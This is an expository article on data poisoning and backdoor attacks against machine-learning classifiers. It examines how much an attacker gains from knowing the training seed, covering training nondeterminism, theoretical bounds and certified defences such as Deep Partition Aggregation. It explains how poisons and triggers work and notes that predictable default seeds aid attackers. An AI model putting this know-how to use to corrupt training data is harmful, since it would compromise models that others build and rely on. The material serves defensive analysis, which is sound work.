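# Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks When the Attacker Does Not Know the Training Randomness

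## What is random in training, and what poisoning and backdoor attacks are

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves in use. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that plants a hidden behaviour in the model, which appears only when an input contains a particular pattern or phrase, called the trigger. These attacks are possible because developers gather training data from places they do not control. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a simple route in which an outsider puts corrupted files on the web and waits for a data-harvesting program to collect them.

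This kind of attacker must have the files in place before the victim (the party that trains on them, and by extension the resulting model) begins training. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data usually produce different models. The attacker therefore has to prepare the files without knowing exactly which model will result. How much this hinders the attack depends on what varies from run to run.

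### The random choices in one training run

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. This section uses the set-up in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* as its example. Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small classifier hundreds of times on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes.

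At the start of a training run, the program draws the initial weights at random, commonly from a bell-shaped distribution around zero. This randomness is useful because units that started with identical weights would receive identical corrections and never learn to detect different things.

The program then shuffles the images and cuts them into mini-batches, in this case of 512 images each. For every mini-batch it computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the current weights are on those images, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent:

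θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(Bₜ; θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at step t, Bₜ for the mini-batch, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the step size. One pass through all the images, called an epoch, takes about 98 steps. Summers and Dinneen ran 500 epochs and reshuffled the images for each one. The shuffle decides which images share a batch and when each image is used. A poisoned image used at step 3 acts on different weight values than it would at step 90.

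The program usually alters each image slightly before it enters the network, a practice called data augmentation. In this example, it crops images at random and flips some left to right. An attacker who has adjusted individual pixels cannot know in advance which of those pixels a crop will remove. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random subset of internal units at each step. Some training methods add random noise, as differentially private training does to limit any single example's influence on the model.

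All of these choices come from pseudorandom generators, programs that turn a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. The same generator with the same seed always gives the same sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) points out that an attacker who obtains the seed can derive the initial weights, the batch order and the dropout masks. The attacker would also need matching software and hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed.

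Training results can still vary even when the seed, software and machine are the same. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of a sum affects its total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and some operations add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish. cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, can also time several algorithms and use the fastest, and timing noise may change which one it picks. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for the training library, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds.

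Summers and Dinneen measured the effect of cuDNN's variation on a single operation and found a difference of 0.003%. Training greatly magnifies such differences. In one experiment, they held every random choice fixed and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number can express. After three epochs, the altered model was 41.27% accurate and the original was 30.85% accurate. By the end of training, the two accuracies were close again, at 90.12% and 90.0%, but the models had converged to different weights.

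The same instability explains why varying any one source of randomness has nearly the same effect as varying all of them together. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 models for each row below.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two models disagreed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
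| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN's hardware-level variation | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Training looks stable to a developer who watches overall accuracy, but two runs with the same accuracy give different answers on about one test image in ten. This matters to an attacker who wants one particular picture misclassified, because success depends on a single prediction. A poison that works on the attacker's own model may therefore fail on the victim's. These measurements were made on clean data, so they do not give the failure rate of any attack.

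They also suggest that knowing only part of the randomness helps an attacker little when training is long. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports this with 4,000 runs of 64 epochs, in which the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158% when only the initial weights varied and 0.160% when the data order and augmentation varied too. The difference was larger in single-epoch runs, where varying any one source gave 25–40% less variance than varying all three.

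Whether hardware adds randomness to training depends on the machine and the engineering. In the experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), predictions matched on CPUs once every other source of randomness was fixed, but on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps. Engineers can now remove this variation from very large runs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end, partly because it collects partial sums in separate buffers and adds them in a fixed order. Donaghy and colleagues went further with their own language model by letting anyone replay a training step on a different type of chip and get exactly the same bits. This kind of determinism helps auditors, and it also means that the seed, data and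 code completely determine the finished model.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

The victim's starting point also matters. A victim who trains from scratch begins with random weights, while one who fine-tunes begins with a model that someone else has trained and adapts it to a new task with less data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, uses a version of fine-tuning in which the pretrained part of the network stays frozen. That part converts each image into a list of numerical features, and the victim trains only a classification layer on top.

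If the pretrained model is public, the attacker can download it and so knows most of the weights in advance. The remaining randomness may also have less effect. Summers and Dinneen found that the instability disappears in linear models, which are networks with a single layer. After a one-bit change to the initial weights, training stayed close to its original path throughout. A single linear layer on top of frozen features is such a model, so an attacker should be able to predict it well without the seed. Fine-tuning the whole network is harder to predict because the batch order still makes runs diverge, even though the starting weights are known.

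*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) observes that the dominant attacks using correctly labelled images at the time relied on knowing the victim's feature extractor, and failed when the victim trained from scratch. Success against a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a model trained from random weights.

### Kinds of poisoning attack

Attackers corrupt training data for different purposes. An availability attack degrades a model's overall performance until the model is useless. In an example from Goldblum and colleagues, an attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. After training on it, the spam filter begins to mark legitimate mail as spam. Routine accuracy checks tend to reveal this kind of damage.

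Targeted poisoning causes an error on one chosen input, which the attacker does not alter, without affecting overall performance. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a parrot. The attacker slightly changes a small part of the training set, and the trained network classifies that photograph as a dog but still recognises an eagle, an owl and a lovebird.

A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The network learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the inputs given to the model when it is in use.

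BadNets is a dirty-label attack, because anyone who looked at the stamped images would see that their labels were wrong. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples carry labels that a human would accept as correct. Attackers are often limited to clean labels because of how the victim gets its labels. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where an attacker can submit files to a shared threat database but antivirus software assigns the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

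The attacker's budget is the number or fraction of training examples they may add, remove or change. In CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% is 500 images. Clean-label attacks on images usually also limit how much each image may differ from the original. For instance, Huang and colleagues allowed a slight recolouring plus a change of at most 8 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

### What a threat model has to state

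A threat model describes the attacker that a researcher assumes. It should state the attacker's goal, budget and access. Access covers whether the attacker can only add data, can change existing examples or their labels, can alter inputs after deployment, or can modify the training code. The threat model should also state what the attacker knows about the victim's data, network architecture, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) and training randomness.

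In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared published attacks under the same conditions and found them highly sensitive to the test set-up. They also noted that researchers had tested attacks with the same objective under different conditions, so the published success rates were not comparable.

Of the things an attacker may know, the training randomness is the easiest for authors to leave vague. The usual terms, "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for one with little or none, do not settle whether the attacker knows it. NIST's definition of white-box knowledge mentions the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, but not the seed. Cinà and colleagues include the initialisation among the things an attacker may know. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer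 Programming* (2026) goes much further and assumes an attacker who knows the value of every weight at every training step. By contrast, the attacker in the backdoor paper *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) can alter a fraction of a public dataset but has no access to the victim's training procedure or architecture.

### Private, public and chosen randomness

Three conditions cover the possibilities. Under private randomness, the attacker must fix the poisoned data without knowing the victim's random choices. Under public randomness, the attacker knows those choices before fixing the data but cannot influence them. The theoretical paper *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses "private" and "public" randomness in this sense. Under chosen randomness, the attacker sets some or all of the random choices.

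To compare the conditions, suppose the victim will use one of three equally likely seeds and the attacker can use only one of two candidate poisons.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poison | works | fails | fails |
| Second poison | fails | works | fails |

Under private randomness, the attacker must choose one poison before learning the seed. Each poison works on one of the three seeds, so the attack succeeds with probability 1/3, and choosing between the poisons at random does not improve this. Under public randomness, the attacker sees the seed first, uses the first poison on seed 1 and the second on seed 2, and fails only on seed 3, so the probability of success rises to 2/3. An attacker who can choose the randomness always succeeds by setting the seed to 1 and using the first poison.

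Under private randomness, the attacker looks for the one poison with the highest average success over all seeds. Under public randomness, the attacker finds the best poison for each seed, and success is then averaged over the seeds. The second average is never lower than the first, and an attacker who also chooses the seed does at least as well as one who only knows it. The two averages can be equal. If the first poison in the example also worked on seed 2, it would succeed with probability 2/3 under private randomness too, and knowing the seed would add nothing. This is why attackers who don't know the seed try to build poisons that work across many seeds, usually by testing them on surrogate models that they train to predict how the victim will respond.

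The most important measure for private randomness is the retraining success rate. To measure it, a researcher fixes one poisoned dataset, trains many fresh models on it with new random choices each time, and records the share of runs in which the attack works. Each poison in the table has a rate of 1/3. A researcher who saw only one successful run could not tell such a poison from one that works every time.

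An outside attacker normally does not know the training randomness because the data is poisoned before training begins. The attacker publishes the corrupted files, a harvesting program collects them weeks or months later, and the victim starts training later still. Often, the random seed has not been chosen when the attacker must finalize the files. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the initial weights and the batch order as unknown to the attacker. The victim may also train several models on the same data, with new random values each time.

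The exceptions arise when the victim's choices are predictable. Prabhu and colleagues found that Keras, a popular programming interface for neural networks, derives its default seed from a fixed string, and that the examples in PyTorch's documentation set the seed to 0. An attacker who guesses such a seed must also reproduce the victim's software and hardware and know how many examples the victim will train on, because the shuffle depends on that number. An attacker needs a different kind of access to choose the randomness instead of guessing it. NIST lists the random number generator among the code that an attacker might modify, and a victim who pays an outside company to train a model leaves every random choice to that company.

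Security researchers nevertheless often assume that the attacker knows more than an outsider would. NIST and Cinà and colleagues both justify this on the grounds that a white-box attacker represents the worst case and so makes a good test of a defence. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows the seed will also withstand an otherwise identical attacker who doesn't. The assumption also covers leaks and insiders, and it can simplify the mathematics, because training with fixed random choices is an ordinary function from a dataset to a model.

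An attack that succeeds when the attacker knows the seed shows only that the system is vulnerable to someone who has the seed. For an outsider who must publish the data months before the training run, the success rate could be anywhere from zero to the reported figure, and the only way to find out is to retrain with fresh randomness.

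## Proofs about learners whose random bits the attacker can or cannot see

Learning theorists have proved exactly how much an attacker gains from seeing the training randomness, at least for learners simple enough to analyse. These results concern targeted poisoning and cover every possible attack within a given budget.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines a learner as a training procedure that takes a set S of m labelled examples and a random string r, which serves as the seed, and returns a classifier. The attacker knows the procedure, all of S, and one test example, an input x with its correct label y. This is far more than an outsider who plants files on the web would know. Under private randomness, the attacker knows everything except r. The attacker has unlimited computing time and may replace up to b training examples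 with any others, including mislabelled ones.

### Two ways to measure the damage

For a poisoned set S′, let err(r, S′) equal 1 if the classifier trained on S′ with random string r gives x the wrong label, and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues define two losses:

default loss = max over S′ of err(r, S′)

weak loss = max over S′ of [average over r of err(r, S′)]

The default loss models public randomness, where r is drawn first and the attacker then picks the worst poisoned set for that r. The weak loss models private randomness, where the attacker commits to one S′ before the learner draws a fresh r. The average in brackets is the retraining success rate of S′, so the weak loss is the highest such rate that any poisoned set within the budget can reach. Averaging either loss over all test examples gives the corresponding risk.

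The weak risk is at most the default risk averaged over r. For any poisoned set S* and any r, err(r, S*) is at most the maximum of err(r, S′) over all poisoned sets S′, because S* is one of them. Averaging over r shows that the retraining success rate of S* is at most the average default loss. This is true for every S*, so the weak loss, which is the highest retraining success rate of any poisoned set, is also at most the average default loss. Averaging over test examples gives the same inequality for the risks.

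The comparison holds only on average. On seed 3 of the earlier three-seed example, where neither poison works, the default loss is 0, while the weak loss is 1/3.

### Training on a small random sample

Gao and colleagues ask whether a task that is learnable from clean data stays learnable under attack. They describe a task by its hypothesis class, the set of classifiers under consideration, such as halfspaces, which divide the input space with a flat boundary. In the realizable case, some classifier in the class labels everything correctly. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a learner with enough examples can get its error below any chosen level with any chosen probability below 1.

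If the attacker cannot see r, a simple learner can limit the effect of poisoning by training only on k = √(m/b) examples drawn at random. With m = 1,000,000 examples and b = 100 poisons, k is √10,000 = 100. Each drawn example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a poison, so the probability that the draw contains any poison is at most kb/m = 1%. In all other runs, the learner returns exactly the classifier it would have returned on clean data with the same draw. The attack can therefore raise the probability of an error on x by at most one percentage point, whatever the poisons look like.

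An attacker who sees the draw can use the budget of 100 to replace all 100 chosen examples, so the learner trains only on poison. When the randomness is private, the same learner on the same data is almost immune to an attacker with this budget.

The drawback of this protection is that the learner throws away 99.99% of its data. Drawing 1,000 examples would give a better classifier but raise the bound on the chance of including a poison to 10%. Gao and colleagues' choice of k balances these two effects, and it works as long as the poisons' share of the data keeps shrinking as the dataset grows. If the dataset grows to 100 million examples and the attacker still has 100 poisons, k rises to 1,000 and the bound falls to 0.1%. If the number of poisons also grows a hundredfold, k stays at 100 and the extra data does not help.

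### Majority votes that withstand an informed attacker

To resist an attacker who knows r, Gao and colleagues use all the data but limit each example's influence. Their method adapts Deep Partition Aggregation, a certified defence for neural networks. The learner splits the training set into t = √(mb) separate blocks, trains one classifier on each, and labels a new input by majority vote.

With the same numbers as before, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 examples. A replaced example affects only the classifier trained on its own block, so 100 poisoned examples can corrupt at most 100 voters. Suppose 6,667 voters label x correctly when the data is clean. The attacker can reduce this to 6,567, which is still a majority. The learner can also certify each prediction by subtracting half the number of voters from the winning vote count. Here the result is 1,667, so no attacker who replaces fewer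 than 1,667 examples can change the prediction.

If the blocks follow the order of the dataset, the learner needs no randomness, so there are no random bits to hide from the attacker. An attacker who can also reorder the data could damage many blocks by shifting examples between them. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues assign each example to a block by hashing the example's content. The random string r selects the hash function, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows r.

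The drawback is that the learner becomes improper, meaning that it can return a classifier outside the hypothesis class. A majority vote among halfspaces, for example, is usually not a halfspace, because combining several flat boundaries generally produces a bent one. The vote is also harder to interpret and slower to use, because every prediction requires running thousands of classifiers. The subsampling learner avoids these problems because it returns a halfspace whenever the method it runs on the sample does.

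Both guarantees hold only if the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero. Gao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary by giving an attack on halfspaces that works for any constant share, however small. The data lies on two parallel circles, one above the other, with positive labels on the upper circle and negative labels on the lower one. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A slightly tilted plane then separates the poisoned labels perfectly. A learner accurate enough to find a tilted plane when the true classifier is one will also find this plane, and so misclassify the target. With enough data, the attacker can do this to almost any target.

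This attack depends only on the training set and the target. The attacker never uses r, so hiding the randomness does not help.

Gao and colleagues also ran small experiments on real datasets with nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional neural network. The methods with high accuracy on clean data, such as the convolutional network, were more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier to cause an error on one particular input. Neither dropout on the inputs nor L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, helped to defend the models. Dropout adds randomness to training, but any protection it gives is different from that of subsampling, because a learner with dropout still trains on every poisoned example, while the subsampling learner usually trains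 on none.

### Clean labels: error proportional to the budget

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) determines how much error is unavoidable when the attacker controls a constant share η of the data. The answer depends on the VC dimension d, which measures the flexibility of a hypothesis class as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in p dimensions, d is p + 1 if the boundary can lie anywhere.

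In the realizable case, the lowest achievable error is of order d × η. Hanneke and colleagues prove the upper bound with another majority vote, but they use fewer and larger blocks. With a million examples and η = 0.01%, which is again 100 poisons, there are 700 blocks of about 1,430 examples. The argument has three steps:

1. On n clean examples, a classical method called the one-inclusion graph algorithm has an expected error of at most d/(n + 1). For blocks of this size, that is at most 7dη.
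2. If the voters are wrong 7dη of the time on average, then the probability that a sixth or more of them are wrong on the same input is at most six times that, or 42dη.
3. The attacker can corrupt at most another sixth of the voters. Unless the unlikely event in step 2 occurs, fewer than a third are wrong in total, and the majority is right.

The error under attack is therefore at most 42dη, or 4.2% when d = 10. The learner is deterministic, so the bound holds whatever the attacker knows.

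This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' attack on halfspaces, which succeeds almost every time at any constant attacker's share of the data. That attack defeats learners whose error on clean data is well below the attacker's share. Hanneke and colleagues' learner has blocks of a fixed size, so it has no guarantee of reaching such a low error even without an attacker. It gives up fine detail, including the attacker's short arc.

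For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues construct a distribution with one common point and several rare ones, each with probability η/2. The attacker's budget is about twice the number of copies of any one rare point in the training set, so the attacker can usually relabel all of them and remove all evidence of the true label. The learner then has to guess, and for one of the two relabellings it guesses wrong at least half the time. The error is therefore at least dη/32, up to a ceiling of 1%, for some distribution. Again, the attacker does not need to see the random bits. In the realizable case, then, the best possible error is of order dη whether the randomness is private or public, and a deterministic learner can achieve it.

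However, "of order" leaves out the constants, 42 and 1/32, which differ by a factor of more than 1,300. The bounds are also of little use for high-dimensional data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a two-class linear classifier for such images has a VC dimension of 3,073. At η = 0.01%, the upper bound is 42 × 3,073 × 0.0001, or about 13, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

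### Noisy labels: why deterministic learners fail

In the agnostic case, even the best classifier in the class makes some errors, at a rate called OPT. The usual goal is an error rate of OPT plus a small excess error, which here should go to zero as the attacker's budget does. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no deterministic learner can achieve this under targeted poisoning.

Their proof uses a single input whose label is random, like the toss of a biased coin. Chornomaz and colleagues later used the same problem and called it the poisoned coin problem. The attacker picks the probability p that the coin lands on 1. The learner receives n tosses and must predict one more. The attacker sees all the tosses, including the one to be predicted, and may change a share η of the training tosses before the learner receives them.

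A deterministic learner maps each sequence of tosses to a prediction. A sensible learner predicts 0 when p = 0, because every toss is then 0, and predicts 1 when p = 1. The probability that it predicts 1 changes continuously with p, so it equals one half at some value of p. At that value, a theorem by Talagrand implies that almost every sequence of tosses can be turned into one that produces the opposite prediction by changing roughly √n tosses, up to a logarithmic factor. The attacker can therefore choose the prediction almost every time by changing a share of the dataset that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

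In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 500. An attacker who can change 2,000 tosses, or 0.2% of the data, can therefore push a majority vote over all the tosses to the wrong side in more than 99.99% of cases. Without an attacker, any prediction is wrong half the time, so the attack roughly doubles the error.

Later accounts of this result differ from the wording of the theorem. What Hanneke and colleagues state is that, for any deterministic learner and any class with at least two hypotheses, there is a distribution on which the error under attack is at least

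2·OPT + Ω(η′) − O(1/n)

when the attacker's budget is η′ plus a term of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. Here Ω(η′) stands for at least a constant times η′, and O(1/n) for at most a constant times 1/n. Chornomaz and colleagues describe the same result as showing that an attacker can drive the error of a deterministic learner close to 1. The proof supports this stronger description. It constructs a coin on which the learner is wrong with probability 1 − O(1/n), although OPT is at most one half, and then derives the bound in terms of 2·OPT.

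Under both versions, deterministic learners can still succeed on some noisy data. Hanneke and colleagues also construct a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times OPT plus a constant times dη. This guarantee can be useful when OPT is small, but it gives no useful bound when OPT is close to one half, as it can be for the coin. They left open whether a randomised learner could do better.

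### What randomness gains in the coin problem

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that it can. They first consider a learner that draws about 1/η tosses at random and predicts the majority outcome. For η = 0.01%, the learner draws 10,000 tosses, of which one on average is poisoned. A single changed toss matters only if the vote is almost tied, which happens with a probability of order 1/√10,000, or about 1%. In general, the attacker's gain is of order √η.

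No learner can do much better. To be accurate on clean data, the learner has to switch from mostly predicting 0 to mostly predicting 1 over a range of width about √η as p passes one half. A slower switch would cause too many errors even without an attack, but a fast switch makes the prediction sensitive to small changes in the data. For η = 0.01%, suppose the probability of predicting 1 rises by one half as p goes from 49% to 51%. Then at some value of p, shifting the data up by η rather than down by η changes that probability by at least half a percentage point. The attacker sets the coin to that value and shifts the data away from the correct answer. This attack works even if the attacker does not know r.

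For a class of VC dimension d, the problem resembles d separate coins. The attacker can spend the entire budget on the target's coin, which accounts for only 1/d of the data, so η effectively becomes dη. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. They also show that more data does not eliminate this error, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

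Simple subsampling does not reach this rate for general classes, because a standard learner may change its output completely in response to a few altered examples. The learner that Chornomaz and colleagues use for a finite class picks a hypothesis h with probability proportional to

exp(−t·L(h))

where L(h) is the error of h on the training set and t controls how strongly the learner favours accurate hypotheses. This rule is known from differential privacy. Poisoning a share η of the data changes each L(h) by at most η, so it changes the probability of each hypothesis by a factor of at most exp(2tη). In a class of two hypotheses with η = 0.01%, their choice of t is about 83, and no probability can change by more than about 1.7% of its value. For infinite classes, the learner first uses a small random sample to select a finite set of representative hypotheses.

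The constants are again far apart. The upper bound on the excess error is 36√(dη) × log(e/(dη)), and the lower bound is √(dη)/36. The upper bound is below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million. The theorem shows how the error grows with the budget, but it does not give a usable error rate for a budget like 0.01%.

### Making public randomness as safe as private randomness

To an attacker who knows r, a randomised learner is a deterministic function of the data, but Hanneke and colleagues' attack may still not apply. It requires the attacker to set the coin to the exact value at which the learner is undecided. If that value depends on r, and the distribution must be fixed before the learner draws r, the attacker cannot know which value to choose.

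Chornomaz and colleagues generalize this observation by showing that any learner that is safe under private randomness can be converted into one that is equally safe under public randomness. Let A(S)(x) be the probability, over all random strings, that the original learner predicts 1 for input x after training on S. The new learner draws a single number r between 0 and 1 and uses it as a threshold for every training set and every input. It predicts 1 if r ≤ A(S)(x), and 0 otherwise. For any given dataset, it predicts 1 exactly as often as the original learner did, and only the mapping from random strings to predictions changes.

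Suppose the correct label of x is 0, the original learner wrongly predicts 1 with probability 0.10 on clean data, and the worst poisoned set within the budget raises this to 0.15. An attacker who can see r then faces one of three situations:

| Threshold r | Prediction on clean data | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | wrong | nothing is needed |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.15 | right | make it wrong with the worst poisoned set |
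| Above 0.15 | right | nothing, because no poisoned set raises the probability this far |

The informed attacker succeeds with probability 0.15, exactly the same as an attacker who never sees r.

The original learner lacks this protection. Seven poisoned sets might each cause an error on a different 15% of the random strings and together cover every string. An attacker who had to commit in advance would then succeed 15% of the time, while one who saw r first could always pick a set that worked. The shared threshold removes this advantage because if a poisoned set with an error probability of 0.12 works for some r, a set with an error probability of 0.15 works for that r too. The attacker therefore gains nothing by choosing a different set after seeing r. In the earlier example with three seeds, where each poison succeeded on a different seed, the conversion would make both succeed on the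 same third of the random strings, reducing the informed attacker's success rate from 2/3 to 1/3.

The table below shows how large the effect can be in the coin problem. It gives the probability of a wrong prediction for a fair coin when the attacker may change 100 of the million training tosses. The figures use the normal approximation to the number of heads. Without an attacker, every entry would be 50%.

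| Learner | What the attacker sees of the randomness | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 1,000,000 tosses | there is none | 58% |
| Majority of 10,000 tosses drawn at random | nothing | 51% |
| Majority of 10,000 tosses drawn at random | which tosses the learner draws | 98% |
| The same learner converted to a shared threshold | the threshold | 51% |

If the attacker's share stays at 0.01%, the majority vote over all the tosses also gets worse as the dataset grows, and its error reaches 98% with 100 million tosses.

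Unlike a shared random threshold, a majority vote in effect fixes the threshold at one half. In the example with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.15, a majority vote over many runs of the learner would be better, since it would be right with or without the attack. But if poisoning can raise the probability of an error from 0.48 to 0.52, a majority vote goes from always right to always wrong, whereas a random threshold's error rate only rises from 48% to 52%. Close votes like this are typical with noisy labels, which is why majority votes suffice in the realizable case and fail in the agnostic one.

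Like Gao and colleagues' voting scheme, the converted learner resists an informed attacker but may be improper. It decides each input separately by comparing a probability with r, so the resulting classifier may lie outside the hypothesis class. Resisting an informed attacker does not always require improper learning. For halfspaces, Hanneke and colleagues construct a deterministic learner that always returns a halfspace and has error at most 20d³η in the realizable case. This bound is a factor of d² worse than the best possible rate because the learner must stay inside the class.

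### Why an ordinary neural network is different

The conversion requires A(S)(x), the learner's probability of predicting 1 over all its random strings. Ordinary neural network training draws one seed and produces one model. That model gives a prediction for x but no information about how many other seeds would have led to the same prediction. Ordinary training also doesn't make different poisons cause errors on the same seeds, so an attacker who knows the seed may still gain by choosing the poison to suit it.

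Chornomaz and colleagues describe their construction as efficient given "black-box access" to the original learner, which means the ability to run it without looking inside. For a neural network, each run is a complete training run. If the true probability is 0.15, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,275 runs on the same data, and the estimate still only approximates what the theorem requires. If the attacker could also see the seeds of those runs, they could search for a poisoned dataset that works unusually well on those seeds.

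The subsampling guarantee does not carry over to networks trained for many epochs either, because it depends on the learner almost never using a poisoned example, and these networks normally use every example in every epoch. A hidden seed may still protect such a network, but none of these theorems quantifies how much.

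## Certified defences and what each assumes about the seed

A certified defence gives each prediction a proven lower bound on how many training examples an attacker would have to add, remove or alter to change the prediction. Several certified defences work with neural networks. Some fix every random choice in advance, and their certificates hold even if the attacker knows those choices. Others certify an average over random choices, and their proofs assume the attacker commits to the poison before seeing those choices.

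### Deep Partition Aggregation

The standard example of the first kind comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, whose voting scheme Gao and colleagues later adapted for their majority-vote learner. Each insertion or deletion of a training example costs the attacker one unit of budget. A changed image or label costs two, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting the altered version. The defence has four steps:

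1. Assign each example to one of k partitions with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example's content into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Sort the examples in each partition by their pixel values, so that the order in which they arrived has no effect.
3. Train one network on each partition, using the partition's index as the random seed. Partition 7 gets seed 7.
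4. Show a new input to all k networks and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class with the lower index wins.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so an insertion or deletion changes exactly one partition. The other k − 1 networks train on the same examples in the same order with the same seed, come out identical and cast the same votes. For each unit of budget, the attacker can at best move one vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winning class c has n(c) votes, the certificate is

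ρ = ½ × [n(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of (n(c′) + tie(c′))], rounded down

where tie(c′) is 1 if the rival class c′ has a lower index than c, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 networks vote 35 to 15 in favour of class c. Ten changes could tie the vote at 25 each. If c wins ties, the prediction stays the same, and the certificate is (35 − 15)/2 = 10. If the runner-up wins ties, the tenth change would flip the prediction, and the certificate is (35 − 16)/2 = 9.5, which rounds down to 9.

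The victim computes the certificate from the data in hand, which may already contain poison. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any two datasets that differ by at most ρ insertions and deletions. If the attacker stayed within that budget, training on clean data would have given the same prediction, though that prediction may be wrong. The certificate also covers backdoors when the victim computes it for an input that carries the trigger. Poison within the budget can't have changed that prediction, so the trigger has no more effect than it would on a cleanly trained ensemble.

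### Why the seeds are fixed, and why they can be public

The proof compares training on clean data with training on poisoned data, and it holds only if the untouched partitions produce the same votes in both runs. Fresh seeds would violate this condition, because the disagreements that Summers and Dinneen measured between runs on identical data could change several of 50 votes even without an attacker.

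Setting one seed for the whole program would not be enough either. Suppose the program trains the networks one after another and takes all its random numbers from a single stream. Shuffling 1,001 examples uses more random numbers than shuffling 1,000, so one insertion in the first partition would shift the numbers that every later network receives. A single poisoned example could then affect all k votes. Giving each partition its own seed confines the damage to one network.

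The certificate holds even if the seeds are public, because the bound already assumes that every poison switches the vote of the network it reaches from the winning class to the runner-up. An attacker who knows the hash function and all k seeds can simulate each network and search for poisons that come close to this worst case, but can't do better.

The certificate holds even for seeds that the attacker picked, but it is then much less useful. The attacker could look for seeds that give the wrong prediction on clean data, and the certificate would only guarantee that poisoning leaves that prediction unchanged.

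Levine and Feizi also tried giving every partition the same seed, which satisfies the proof equally well. On MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits, an ensemble of 1,200 networks was 95.85% accurate with distinct seeds and 95.33% accurate with a shared seed. The median certificates were 448 and 443, respectively. Levine and Feizi prefer distinct seeds because they make the networks' errors less alike.

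The implementation sets the seed in PyTorch to make training deterministic. On a GPU, the victim must also remove hardware variation for the theorem to apply exactly.

### Accuracy and certificates in the original experiments

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for insertions and deletions. The median certificate is the largest attack against which at least half of test images are correctly classified and certified. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

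| Dataset | Partitions | Examples per partition | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |

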